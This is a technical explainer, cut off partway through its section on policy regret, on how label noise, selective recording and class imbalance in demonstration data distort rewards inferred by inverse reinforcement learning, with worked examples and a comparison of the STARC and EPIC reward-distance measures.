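# Label noise and class imbalance in demonstration data for inverse reinforcement learning

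## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations, and what labels and classes mean here

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer goals from behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, or pieces of text, treated as evidence of what their producer wants. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action and under which the demonstrations make sense. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than it is to write down what doing it well means. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter manoeuvres, taxi route prediction and robots that avoid bumping into pedestrians among its applications.

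Demonstration data are seldom clean. Label noise is any error in a recorded demonstration or its labels, such as a wrong action or an undeserved "expert" tag. Class imbalance means that some behaviours, demonstrators, situations or outcomes make up more of the data than others. Either can distort the inferred reward.

### States, actions and reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed one of the field's main methods using GPS traces from taxis. The traces cover more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 cab drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks. A state is the situation the decision-maker is in, here the road segment the cab is on. An action is a choice available in that state, here a turn at the next intersection. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of turning left at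 a given junction.

The reward is the number that each step earns. For a cab driver it is mostly a cost, in time, fuel and stress. Adding up the rewards of a whole trip gives the return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for such a policy given the reward, while IRL infers the reward from the policy or from samples of it.

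Behaviour cloning copies the driver's turns without inferring a reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot that has memorised turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, while a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads and few stop signs can plan a new route. However, any error in the inferred reward also carries over to new situations where the reward is used.

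The Pittsburgh map had over 300,000 road segments, far too many to estimate a separate reward for each from 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues therefore described every path by 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of single-lane road and number of hard left turns. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of these features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features of a step and w the unknown weights. The feature expectation μ(π) of a policy π is the average discounted total of each feature when following π. Because the reward is linear, the expected return of π is w · μ(π), so two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same return under any weights. Both families of IRL below rely on this fact.

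### Margin methods

A margin method looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The version in Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectation. It then finds the w, of length at most 1, that gives the largest margin t in

w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t, for every policy πⱼ found so far.

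Next it computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and solves for w again. When t falls below a small tolerance, some mixture of the listed policies comes within that tolerance of the expert's return, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng state that this does not recover the true reward. The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator's performance, so if the demonstrator is a mediocre driver, the learner may be one too.

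If the demonstrator is suboptimal, meaning that their behaviour earns less than the maximum possible true reward, there may be no weights under which it scores higher than every alternative. The optimisation can then return w = 0 and t = 0, which gives all behaviour the same reward. Maximum margin planning, a later variant which Gammelli and colleagues also describe, adds a slack variable that lets the demonstrator fall short of the required margin with a penalty. This yields a usable reward from imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues still considered the method weak when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they thought happened quite often.

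### Maximum entropy IRL

Their alternative gives up the demand that the demonstrator come first. It assumes a noisily rational demonstrator, one who chooses better options exponentially more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. The assumption also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. In a deterministic environment like a road map, the probability of a path τ with feature counts f(τ) is

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

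where Z(w) sums the numerator over all possible paths so that the probabilities add to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The name comes from another route to the same formula. Of all the distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, this one has the greatest entropy, so it builds in no preference beyond what those averages require.

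Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) IRL then picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

L(w) = w · f̄ − ln Z(w),

with f̄ the mean feature counts in the data. The derivative of ln Z(w) is the mean feature count that the model predicts, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ),

or demonstrated counts minus predicted counts. Suppose there are two routes to the airport, one by freeway and one by back streets, and the only feature is whether the route uses the freeway. Drivers take the freeway on 80 of 100 recorded trips. At w = 0 the model predicts 50%, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the weight goes up. It stops rising when the prediction reaches 80%, at w = ln 4, or about 1.39.

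A real map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, computing for each turn the summed exponentiated reward of all paths that continue through it. A turn's probability is its share of the total for all turns at that intersection, and a forward pass with these probabilities gives the expected number of visits to each road segment. On trips held out from training, the fitted model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

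When actions have uncertain outcomes, most later work models the noise in each individual choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the probability of an action as proportional to exp(β A(s, a)). The advantage A(s, a) is the difference in return between the action and the best one available. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Choices are random when β is zero and approach the optimum as β grows. This model can disagree with the path model. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the path model gives each route a probability of one third, while a choice-by-choice model gives the lone route one half and the others one quarter each. The same trips can therefore imply different rewards depending on which model the analyst assumes.

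All these versions treat the frequency of behaviour as evidence of reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood tends to give more reward to state-action pairs that demonstrators visit often, even when those visits do not reflect optimal behaviour. Most of the problems with noisy and uneven data follow from this reliance on frequency.

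### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even flawless data would leave the reward undetermined, a problem known as non-identifiability. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already treated this as a key issue, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so is compatible with any record of optimal behaviour. The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward, unless the demonstrator really does choose at random, but it leaves many others. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones remain for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β and unlimited data. One can add a "potential shaping" term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ gives an arbitrary number to each state and s′ is the state that follows s. Any bonus the demonstrator gains on entering a state is lost on leaving it, after adjusting for discounting, so the term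 gives no new reason to go there. One can also shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, even more rewards remain possible, since any reward with the same best actions fits the demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more general state and action spaces and finds that, in one fixed environment, demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the demonstrator never goes. All the rewards consistent with the demonstrations and the stated assumptions make up the feasible reward set. An inferred reward can therefore differ from the true one even when the data are flawless, which makes the effect of bad data harder to measure.

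### What a label is when the data are behaviour

In supervised learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Demonstrations don't come with reward labels, because the reward is unknown and has to be inferred. They do come with other claims, which the inference treats as true.

The most basic label is the action. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of IRL assumes perfectly observed trajectories, but real logs are imperfect. The Pittsburgh GPS data were sparse, so Ziebart and colleagues had to estimate which roads the cabs had taken, split the traces into trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough, and discard about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. Matching a trace to the wrong one of two parallel streets records a false action, and splitting a trip at a long traffic jam would give it a false destination.

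The tag "expert" is also a label. Abbeel and Ng point out that their margin step is equivalent to training a standard classifier, with the label 1 on the expert's feature expectation and −1 on those of the other policies. The tag is wrong whenever the pool of demonstrators includes non-experts. A careless driver's wrong turn, correctly logged, is label noise only if it is tagged "expert". The tag can come in degrees. Kim and colleagues have the analyst declare, for each demonstrator, an upper bound on how far that person falls short of the best possible return, and they keep every reward under which the shortfall stays within the bound. If a declared bound is too tight, the true reward is excluded, and their guarantees assume that this has not happened.

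Quality scores are finer-grained than class labels. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use confidence scores on a small part of the data to decide how much each demonstration should count. Such scores take effort to obtain, so *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) proposes transferring them from a related environment where annotation is easier. Transfer can introduce further errors if quality looks different in the new environment.

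Ranking requires less of the annotator, who only has to say which of two demonstrations is better. The usual model gives the probability of preferring the second as exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, so mistakes are most likely when the returns are close. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, noise of exactly this form leaves less ambiguity about the reward than error-free ranking does, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are, while error-free rankings show only their order. They caution that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. Mistakes made by an annotator who is tired or has misread the instructions will not have this form.

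The last kind of label is the class tag, which might mark an episode as a failure, a segment as showing the robot opening a drawer, or a sentence as toxic. Class tags often matter because of how imbalance is corrected. Reweighting makes some demonstrations count for more in the fit, and resampling draws some more often during training. If either method relies on tags to find the rare class, a wrong tag can cause the correction to be applied to the wrong examples.

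Misspecification can have effects similar to those of label noise even when the labels are clean. A model is misspecified when it assumes the wrong link from reward to behaviour, or when its reward model is too simple to express the true reward. People are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge of their own assumptions, so some misspecification is probably always present.

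### Four kinds of imbalance

An uneven split is a problem only when something other than the demonstrators' preferences produces it. In the airport example, the 80–20 split was the evidence of the drivers' preference, and forcing it to 50–50 would have removed that evidence from the data.

Imbalance between situations is the most familiar kind. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the example of driving data, which consist overwhelmingly of everyday traffic and contain very few scenes with a jaywalker or a hidden pedestrian. Mistakes do the most harm in these rare scenes. Imbalance between behaviours concerns what the demonstrator does. In another example from the paper, most of the objects a person picks up lie on the left of a table, so most of the recorded movements go left, and a robot trained on them may struggle with an object on the right. The two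 kinds of imbalance often overlap, as they do here, because the object's position largely determines the movement. The paper's robots copy actions directly and infer no reward, but an IRL method would receive the same imbalanced data.

Demonstrators can be unequally represented too. A cab driver who works double shifts contributes twice as many trips, so that driver's habits carry twice the weight in the data. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), standard IRL on demonstrations of mixed quality yields an averaged policy, which performs poorly if a large share of them are suboptimal. This imbalance can also create label noise. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), when suboptimal demonstrations dominate, confidence estimates are likely to become biased towards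 them and overstate their quality.

The fourth kind of imbalance, between successes and failures, is acute in robotics, where people usually record demonstrations to show a robot what to do. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that large collections of remotely operated robot data, including Open X-Embodiment and DROID, consist mostly of successes, so they contain few examples that help distinguish acceptable, suboptimal and failed behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) describes such data as useful for copying behaviour but poorly suited to training a model that has to tell partial progress from failure. The imbalance affects MaxEnt IRL somewhat less, because MaxEnt IRL compares the demonstrations with alternatives that the model itself generates. Failed demonstrations can still help, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which they reduced the ambiguity of the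 reward.

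## How wrong labels and uneven data shift the inferred reward

A single choice between two options is simple enough to show exactly how faulty data change an inferred reward. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time. The two probabilities depend only on the gap g, which is the reward of A minus the reward of B:

P(A) = exp(g) / (1 + exp(g)), which rearranges to g = ln(P(A) / P(B)).

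The true gap is therefore ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20, by the same calculation that gave ln 4 for the airport drivers.

Econometricians know this formula as the logit model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that researchers in IRL and economics independently arrived at the same choice probabilities. In both fields, the log ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference in their long-run values. In a one-off choice, that is the difference in their rewards. Economists have studied misrecorded and selectively sampled choices for decades, and much of what follows draws on their work.

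The inferred reward depends directly on the recorded shares, so any error in the shares changes the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the log of the choice probabilities is one of the rewards that explain the behaviour. Here, that reward is −0.11 for A and −2.30 for B, a difference of 2.20.

### Wrong labels

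Suppose a faulty logger replaces a random 20% of the choices with coin flips. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, and the inferred gap falls to ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52. A longer record would not help, because the estimate would converge to 1.52.

Half of the coin flips happen to match the true choice, so the logger turns 10% of As into Bs and 10% of Bs into As. Noise is symmetric when the two error rates are equal, as they are here. If p is the true share of A, q the recorded share and ε the error rate, then

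q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If ε is below one half, q lies on the same side of 50% as p. Symmetric noise therefore shrinks the gap between the two options but keeps their order.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study the usual way of training a language model on a reward, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting policy. They prove that training this way on any reward that ranks the actions correctly will improve on the starting policy, even if the sizes of the gaps between the actions' rewards are wrong.

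That theorem covers single choices, but the return in IRL sums rewards over many steps. Symmetric noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so it can still reverse the order of two plans. With 10% of labels flipped, a true gap of 5 appears as 2.14 and a true gap of 2.20 as 1.52. If one plan gains 5 once and another gains 2.20 twice, the true totals are 5 and 4.39, but the inferred totals are 2.14 and 3.03. A robot using the inferred reward would therefore choose the worse plan.

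A reward function can also lose the order when it has to fit many comparisons at once and cannot match each recorded share separately. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) proves that losses with a certain symmetry preserve order under label noise. The maximum-likelihood fit here minimises cross-entropy, which lacks that symmetry, and the paper shows that some common losses without it do not preserve order.

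One-sided noise can reverse the inferred preference between two options. Suppose A is a highway, B is the frontage road beside it, and map-matching software assigns half of the highway trips to the frontage road but never makes the opposite mistake. The highway's recorded share falls from 90% to 45%, and the inferred gap is ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20. The sign changes once the software misassigns more than 44% of this driver's highway trips. For a driver who takes the highway 60% of the time, the threshold is 17%. Error rates this high occur in human data. Meyer and Mittag (2014) note in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that the share of welfare recipients who fail to report their benefits in US surveys sometimes exceeds 50%.

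They also discuss an earlier result that sounds more reassuring than it is. Let α₀ be the chance that a true B appears as an A, and α₁ the chance that a true A appears as a B. Then

q = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) p.

If the two rates are the same in all circumstances and add up to less than 1, any change in p produces a smaller change in q in the same direction. In the highway example the rates add up to 0.5, so if a new toll cuts highway use by 10 percentage points, the record will show a cut of 5. The direction of the toll's effect can therefore be read correctly from the record, even though the record gives the wrong road as the driver's preference.

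An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them by solving the equation for p. For the coin flips, (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 recovers 0.90. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed rates. If the analyst assumes that the logger flips 15% of labels when it actually flips 10%, the inferred gap is 3.11, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 1.52. At an assumed 18%, the inferred gap is infinite.

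Meyer and Mittag saw something similar in real data when they matched survey answers about food stamps to administrative records. In every case they examined where errors were related to people's circumstances, corrections that assumed no such relation made the bias worse. Corrections that allowed for the relation performed well if they had an accurate model of the errors or validation data.

When the data are rankings, randomising the order in which items are shown gives some protection against errors that depend on that order. Suppose an annotator comparing A with B wrongly picks the first item 40% of the time when the second is better. If the analyst randomises which item comes first, A wins as often as it would with a symmetric error rate of 20%. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence, using the fact that swapping the two items reverses the label.

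However, shuffling cannot remove a bias towards an item itself. Their example of one-sided noise is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. This seems to be such a bias, since the annotator will favour GPT-4's answer wherever it appears.

### Choices missing from the record

An 82% share for A could result from wrong labels, from correct labels with about half of the A choices missing from the log, or from a person who really does choose A 82% of the time. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

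Selective recording can also exaggerate a preference. Suppose the person chooses A 900 times and B 100 times, but the logger keeps every A and only one in five Bs. The record then contains 900 As and 20 Bs, and the inferred gap is ln(900 / 20) = ln 45 = 3.81. An operator who deletes most of the clumsy attempts before saving a dataset would have much the same effect.

The error is exactly ln 5, or 1.61. To see why, let r_A and r_B be the fractions of A and B choices that reach the record. The recorded odds are r_A P(A) / (r_B P(B)), so

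inferred gap = true gap + ln(r_A / r_B).

The error depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates. Neither the strength of the preference nor the size of the dataset affects it.

The remedy is to give each recorded choice a weight of one over its recording rate, which is 1 for an A and 5 for a B. The weighted log-likelihood is

900 ln P(A) + 5 × 20 ln P(B).

Raising g slightly raises ln P(A) in proportion to P(B) and lowers ln P(B) in proportion to P(A). At the maximum the two effects cancel, so 900 P(B) = 100 P(A). The fitted odds are again 9 to 1, and the gap is 2.20. In MaxEnt IRL on whole trajectories, the same weights apply to the average of the demonstrated feature counts, but the calculation of the predicted counts does not change.

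Manski and Lerman (1977) introduced this estimator in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*. They wrote the weight as an option's share in the population divided by its share in the sample. That gives 0.92 for A and 4.6 for B. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and it is again 1 to 5.

For a logit model, one can also fit the unweighted data and subtract ln 5 afterward. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, report that subtraction is slightly more precise if the model is correct, while weighting can do better if the model has the wrong form and the sample is large.

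The subtraction method requires a constant to subtract from. In *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006) explain that in a logit model with a separate constant for each option, selective recording distorts only the constants. The other coefficients, such as the value of a minute saved, are still estimated correctly, even without weights.

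IRL rewards often have no such constants. Ziebart and colleagues, for instance, described every taxi route by the same 22 features, with no separate term for each route. The extra ln 5 then ends up in the feature weights. If time is the only feature and the highway saves ten minutes on every trip, the true weight is 0.22 per minute, but the weight estimated from the selective record is 0.38.

The result about constants also depends on the logit form. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 travellers whose choices followed a nested logit, a model in which some options are closer substitutes than others. They then drew 100 samples in which train users made up 60% of each sample, compared with 13.4% of the population. Fitting the correct nested model without adjusting for the sampling gave significantly wrong values for most of the parameters.

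Inverse weights work only if the analyst knows the recording rates or can work them out from a count of all attempts, including the deleted ones. If the analyst wrongly believes the logger kept one B in three, the weighted gap will be 2.71, still too high by ln(5/3).

The surviving Bs must also be a random selection of all the Bs. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought medical care, and weighting by diagnosis does not remove that difference. Similarly, if an operator keeps B choices only when traffic is light, weighting will give more influence to a few unrepresentative choices, and if no Bs survive, there are none to weight.

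Weights do not restore the lost information either. The standard error of the gap is roughly √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of recorded choices. It is 0.11 for the full 1,000 choices and 0.23 for the selective record, with or without weights. A program that counts the 20 weighted Bs as 100 separate observations will wrongly report 0.11. *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to the choice-model R package choicer, therefore recommends "sandwich" standard errors, which allow for unequal weights.

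By the same formula, losing common choices increases the standard error much less than losing rare ones. Suppose the logger keeps all 100 Bs and a random 100 of the 900 As. If the analyst knows these rates and corrects for them, the standard error is 0.14, not much worse than the 0.11 from the full data, even though only a fifth of the data remains. King and Zeng recommend sampling this way on purpose. In their dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were at war, and they argue that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones with little effect on their conclusions.

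### One gap for two situations

Data can be uneven even when every label is right and no choice is missing. Let A now mean keeping speed and B mean braking. On a clear road the driver's true gap is +2, so the driver keeps speed 88% of the time. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the gap is −1 and the driver keeps speed only 27% of the time. A real driver would brake far more often, but modest numbers make the effect easier to follow. Suppose the reward model has no feature for pedestrians, so it must use one gap for both situations.

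If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the two situations in the data, and p₁ and p₂ the driver's probabilities of keeping speed in them, the likelihood is highest when

fitted P(A) = ρ₁p₁ + ρ₂p₂.

With 95% clear roads and 5% pedestrians, the fitted probability is 85.0% and the gap is 1.74. With equal shares, the probability is 57.5% and the gap is 0.30. Both gaps are positive, so both inferred rewards favour keeping speed in front of the pedestrian.

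*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* derives the same structure for robots that copy actions directly. Their training loss is a sum over behaviours, each weighted by its share of the data. It also makes no difference whether the two gaps belong to two people or two situations, so IRL on pooled demonstrations yields the averaged policy that Beliaev and Pedarsani warn about.

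The fit averages probabilities, not rewards, so the strength of a preference has little effect on the result. Suppose the gap in front of the pedestrian were −100. The average gap over the data would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, which favours braking. But the driver's probability of keeping speed there can only fall from 27% to zero, so the fitted gap drops only from 1.74 to 1.63 and still favours keeping speed.

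*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model trained on comparisons without the context behind each judgement ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies the same analysis to annotators who disagree.

Reweighting cannot fix this, because the gap is a single number that would have to be positive for the clear road and negative for the pedestrian scenes. Giving each pedestrian scene 19 times the weight turns the 95/5 split into 50/50 but only reduces the gap from 1.74 to 0.30. The gap becomes negative once the pedestrian scenes have more than 62% of the total weight, and it is then wrong for the clear road.

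Weighting can still produce a better compromise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that fitting an overly simple model without weights gives the best approximation for the mix of situations in the training data, which may be a poor one for the mix where the model will be used. If a car will meet the two situations equally often, 0.30 is the best single gap for predicting what the driver would do, but it is wrong in both situations. It predicts that the driver keeps speed 57% of the time, when the true figures are 88% and 27%. Methods that learn the weights during training have the same limit, since they also only change which compromise the model reaches.

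A reward model with a pedestrian feature can have a separate gap for each situation. The log-likelihood then splits into two parts with no parameter in common. Each situation's share multiplies its own part, which changes the height of the peak but not its position. The fit therefore recovers +2 and −1 at any shares, provided that both situations occur in the data. The shares affect only the precision. For 1,000 recorded choices the results are:

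| Clear road / pedestrian | One shared gap | Separate gap, clear road | Separate gap, pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% / 5% | 1.74 | 2 ± 0.10 | −1 ± 0.32 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.30 | 2 ± 0.14 | −1 ± 0.10 |

The figures after ± are approximate standard errors. With 200 choices, ten of them involving a pedestrian, the standard error for the rare gap rises to about 0.7, and the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. More demonstrations with pedestrians would solve that problem, but they would not help the single-gap model.

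*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds well beyond the two-option case. If the model can express the true choice probabilities in every situation, and only the mix of situations differs between training and use, no method beats ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

Their error bound is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n, where n is the number of observations, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information in the training and target mixes. Fisher information measures how precisely a typical observation determines the parameters. For an even target mix, the trace is 2 if the training data are also even and about 10.5 if they are split 95/5. A model trained on the uneven data therefore needs about five times as many observations to predict equally well.

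### When uneven data cause bias

The theorem assumes that each choice is as likely in a given situation in the training data as it is in use. An uneven mix of clear roads and pedestrian scenes is consistent with this assumption, because the driver still brakes 73% of the time in the pedestrian scenes, however few there are. Deleting B choices violates it by raising the share of A in the same situation from 90% to 98%, so the theorem does not cover that case, although the model there was also correct.

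The bias depends on the source of the unevenness. If some situations are rare but the reward model can tell them apart, the estimates for the rare ones are only less certain. If the model has to treat different situations as one, the inferred reward is a compromise that depends on their shares of the data, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. If the chance of recording a choice depends on the choice itself, even a correct model will be biased. Weighting each recorded choice by the inverse of its known recording rate can remove that bias, because it restores the right proportions and there is a single true reward gap that the model can express. In the example of the pedestrian and the clear road, the bias does not come from wrong proportions, so weighting cannot correct it.

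Rare outcomes cause some bias by themselves in small samples. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and they give a rough formula for the size of the error. For 100 choices with 10 Bs, the error in the gap is about 0.04, which is small next to a standard error of 0.33, and it shrinks as the sample grows. It matters more when the rare option is much rarer, reaching about 0.25 with 2 expected Bs in 200 choices.

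Label noise makes weighting riskier because the weight multiplies the false Bs along with the true ones. If an annotator mislabels 2% of the As as Bs in the earlier record of 900 As and 20 Bs, the record will contain 882 As and 38 Bs, and nearly half of the Bs will be false. Weighting the Bs by 5 then gives a gap of ln(882 / 190) = 1.54, which is 0.66 below the truth. The same mistakes in the complete record of 1,000 choices would have lowered the gap by only 0.19. Weighting is still better than leaving the selective record alone, which would give a gap of 3.14.

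## Measuring the error in an inferred reward

With two options, the error in an inferred reward is the inferred gap between their rewards minus the true gap. A full reward function can have thousands of values, and because of non-identifiability, many of them can differ from the true values without changing any decision. A useful measure of error counts only the differences that change behaviour.

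### The distance between two rewards

The most obvious measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of values. If the true reward is +1 for option A and −1 for option B, rewards of +10 and −10 are 12.7 away from the truth but still rank A above B, while rewards of −0.1 and +0.1 are only 1.6 away but rank B above A. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this distance can be arbitrarily large between rewards that rank all policies identically, and arbitrarily small between rewards that rank them in opposite order.

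Potential shaping causes the same problem. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for one street and zero everywhere else. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then adds 9 for entering the street and subtracts 10 for leaving it a step later. The two cancel after discounting, so no driver has a reason to change route, even though two reward values have changed by 9 and 10.

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, removes both effects before it takes a distance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version with three steps. The first finds a canonical form c(R). Among all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping, or by shifts between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average reward the same, c(R) is the one with the smallest length (the square root of its summed squares). The second step divides c(R)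 by its length, which removes the scale. The third takes half the straight-line distance between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. A reward under which all policies are equally good stays at zero in the second step and is at a distance of 0.5 from any other. Skalse and Abate say that two unrelated rewards are also about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives 1/√2, or 0.71, when the normalised rewards are at right angles.

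The driver from the previous section makes a small worked example. The true gap between keeping speed and braking was +2 on a clear road and −1 in front of a pedestrian, and the model without a pedestrian feature inferred 1.74 for both. If the two situations simply alternate, whatever the driver does, the canonical form subtracts each situation's average reward:

| | Clear, keep speed | Clear, brake | Pedestrian, keep speed | Pedestrian, brake |
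| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, canonical | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True reward, normalised | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Inferred reward, canonical | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Inferred reward, normalised | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The distance is 0.58, and almost all of it comes from the pedestrian columns. The fit to evenly split data, which has a gap of 0.30, normalises to the same four numbers, so its distance is also 0.58. Reweighting gave a better compromise for predicting how often the driver keeps speed, but it did not change which policies the reward favours.

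Because STARC distance ignores scale, it can miss errors in the sizes of the gaps. The faulty logger that shrank a single gap from 2.20 to 1.52 produces a distance of zero. If there are two situations, with true gaps of 5 and 2.20, the same noise also distorts the ratio between the gaps, and the distance is 0.10. A researcher who needs the sizes of the gaps, for instance to predict how often people will choose each option, should report them separately.

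What recommends STARC is its link to behaviour. Write J(π) for the true expected return of policy π, and suppose the inferred reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ obeys

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where U is a constant and max J − min J is the difference between the best and worst possible returns. They also prove a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

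### EPIC and its critics

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), an older measure that is still widely used. EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, removing shaping by averaging over randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution, and converts ρ to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, which Gleave and colleagues regard as an advantage because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment.

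Critics see the same feature as a weakness. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Skalse and Abate show that shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes, which changes no behaviour in the given environment, can bring the EPIC distance between two rewards close to its maximum of 1. EPIC does have an upper bound on lost return, but the bound scales with the size of the reward's values. Those values can be large even when the best and worst policies differ little in return, and a policy can then lose most of that difference without exceeding the bound.

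In Skalse and colleagues' experiments with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with lost return, while a comparable version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute errors.

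For imbalanced data, the coverage distribution matters more than any of this. In the driving example, with both actions equally likely, EPIC's correlation formula gives a distance of 0.58 between the two canonical rewards if pedestrian scenes make up half the coverage, but only 0.17 if they make up 5%. An analyst who takes the coverage distribution from the same imbalanced data that caused the error will therefore measure less than a third of the distance that even coverage would give.

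Gleave and colleagues built an extreme case, a "Mirage" reward that matches the true one except near a single state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 with coverage from an expert's trajectories, which rarely go near that state, and 0.397 with coverage from a mixture of expert and random trajectories. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

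### The return lost by optimising the inferred reward

Many studies skip the distance and look at behaviour. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), for example, evaluates its inferred rewards by training a policy on each and recording the policy's average return in a standard simulator. Policy regret is the shortfall from the best possible return:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂),

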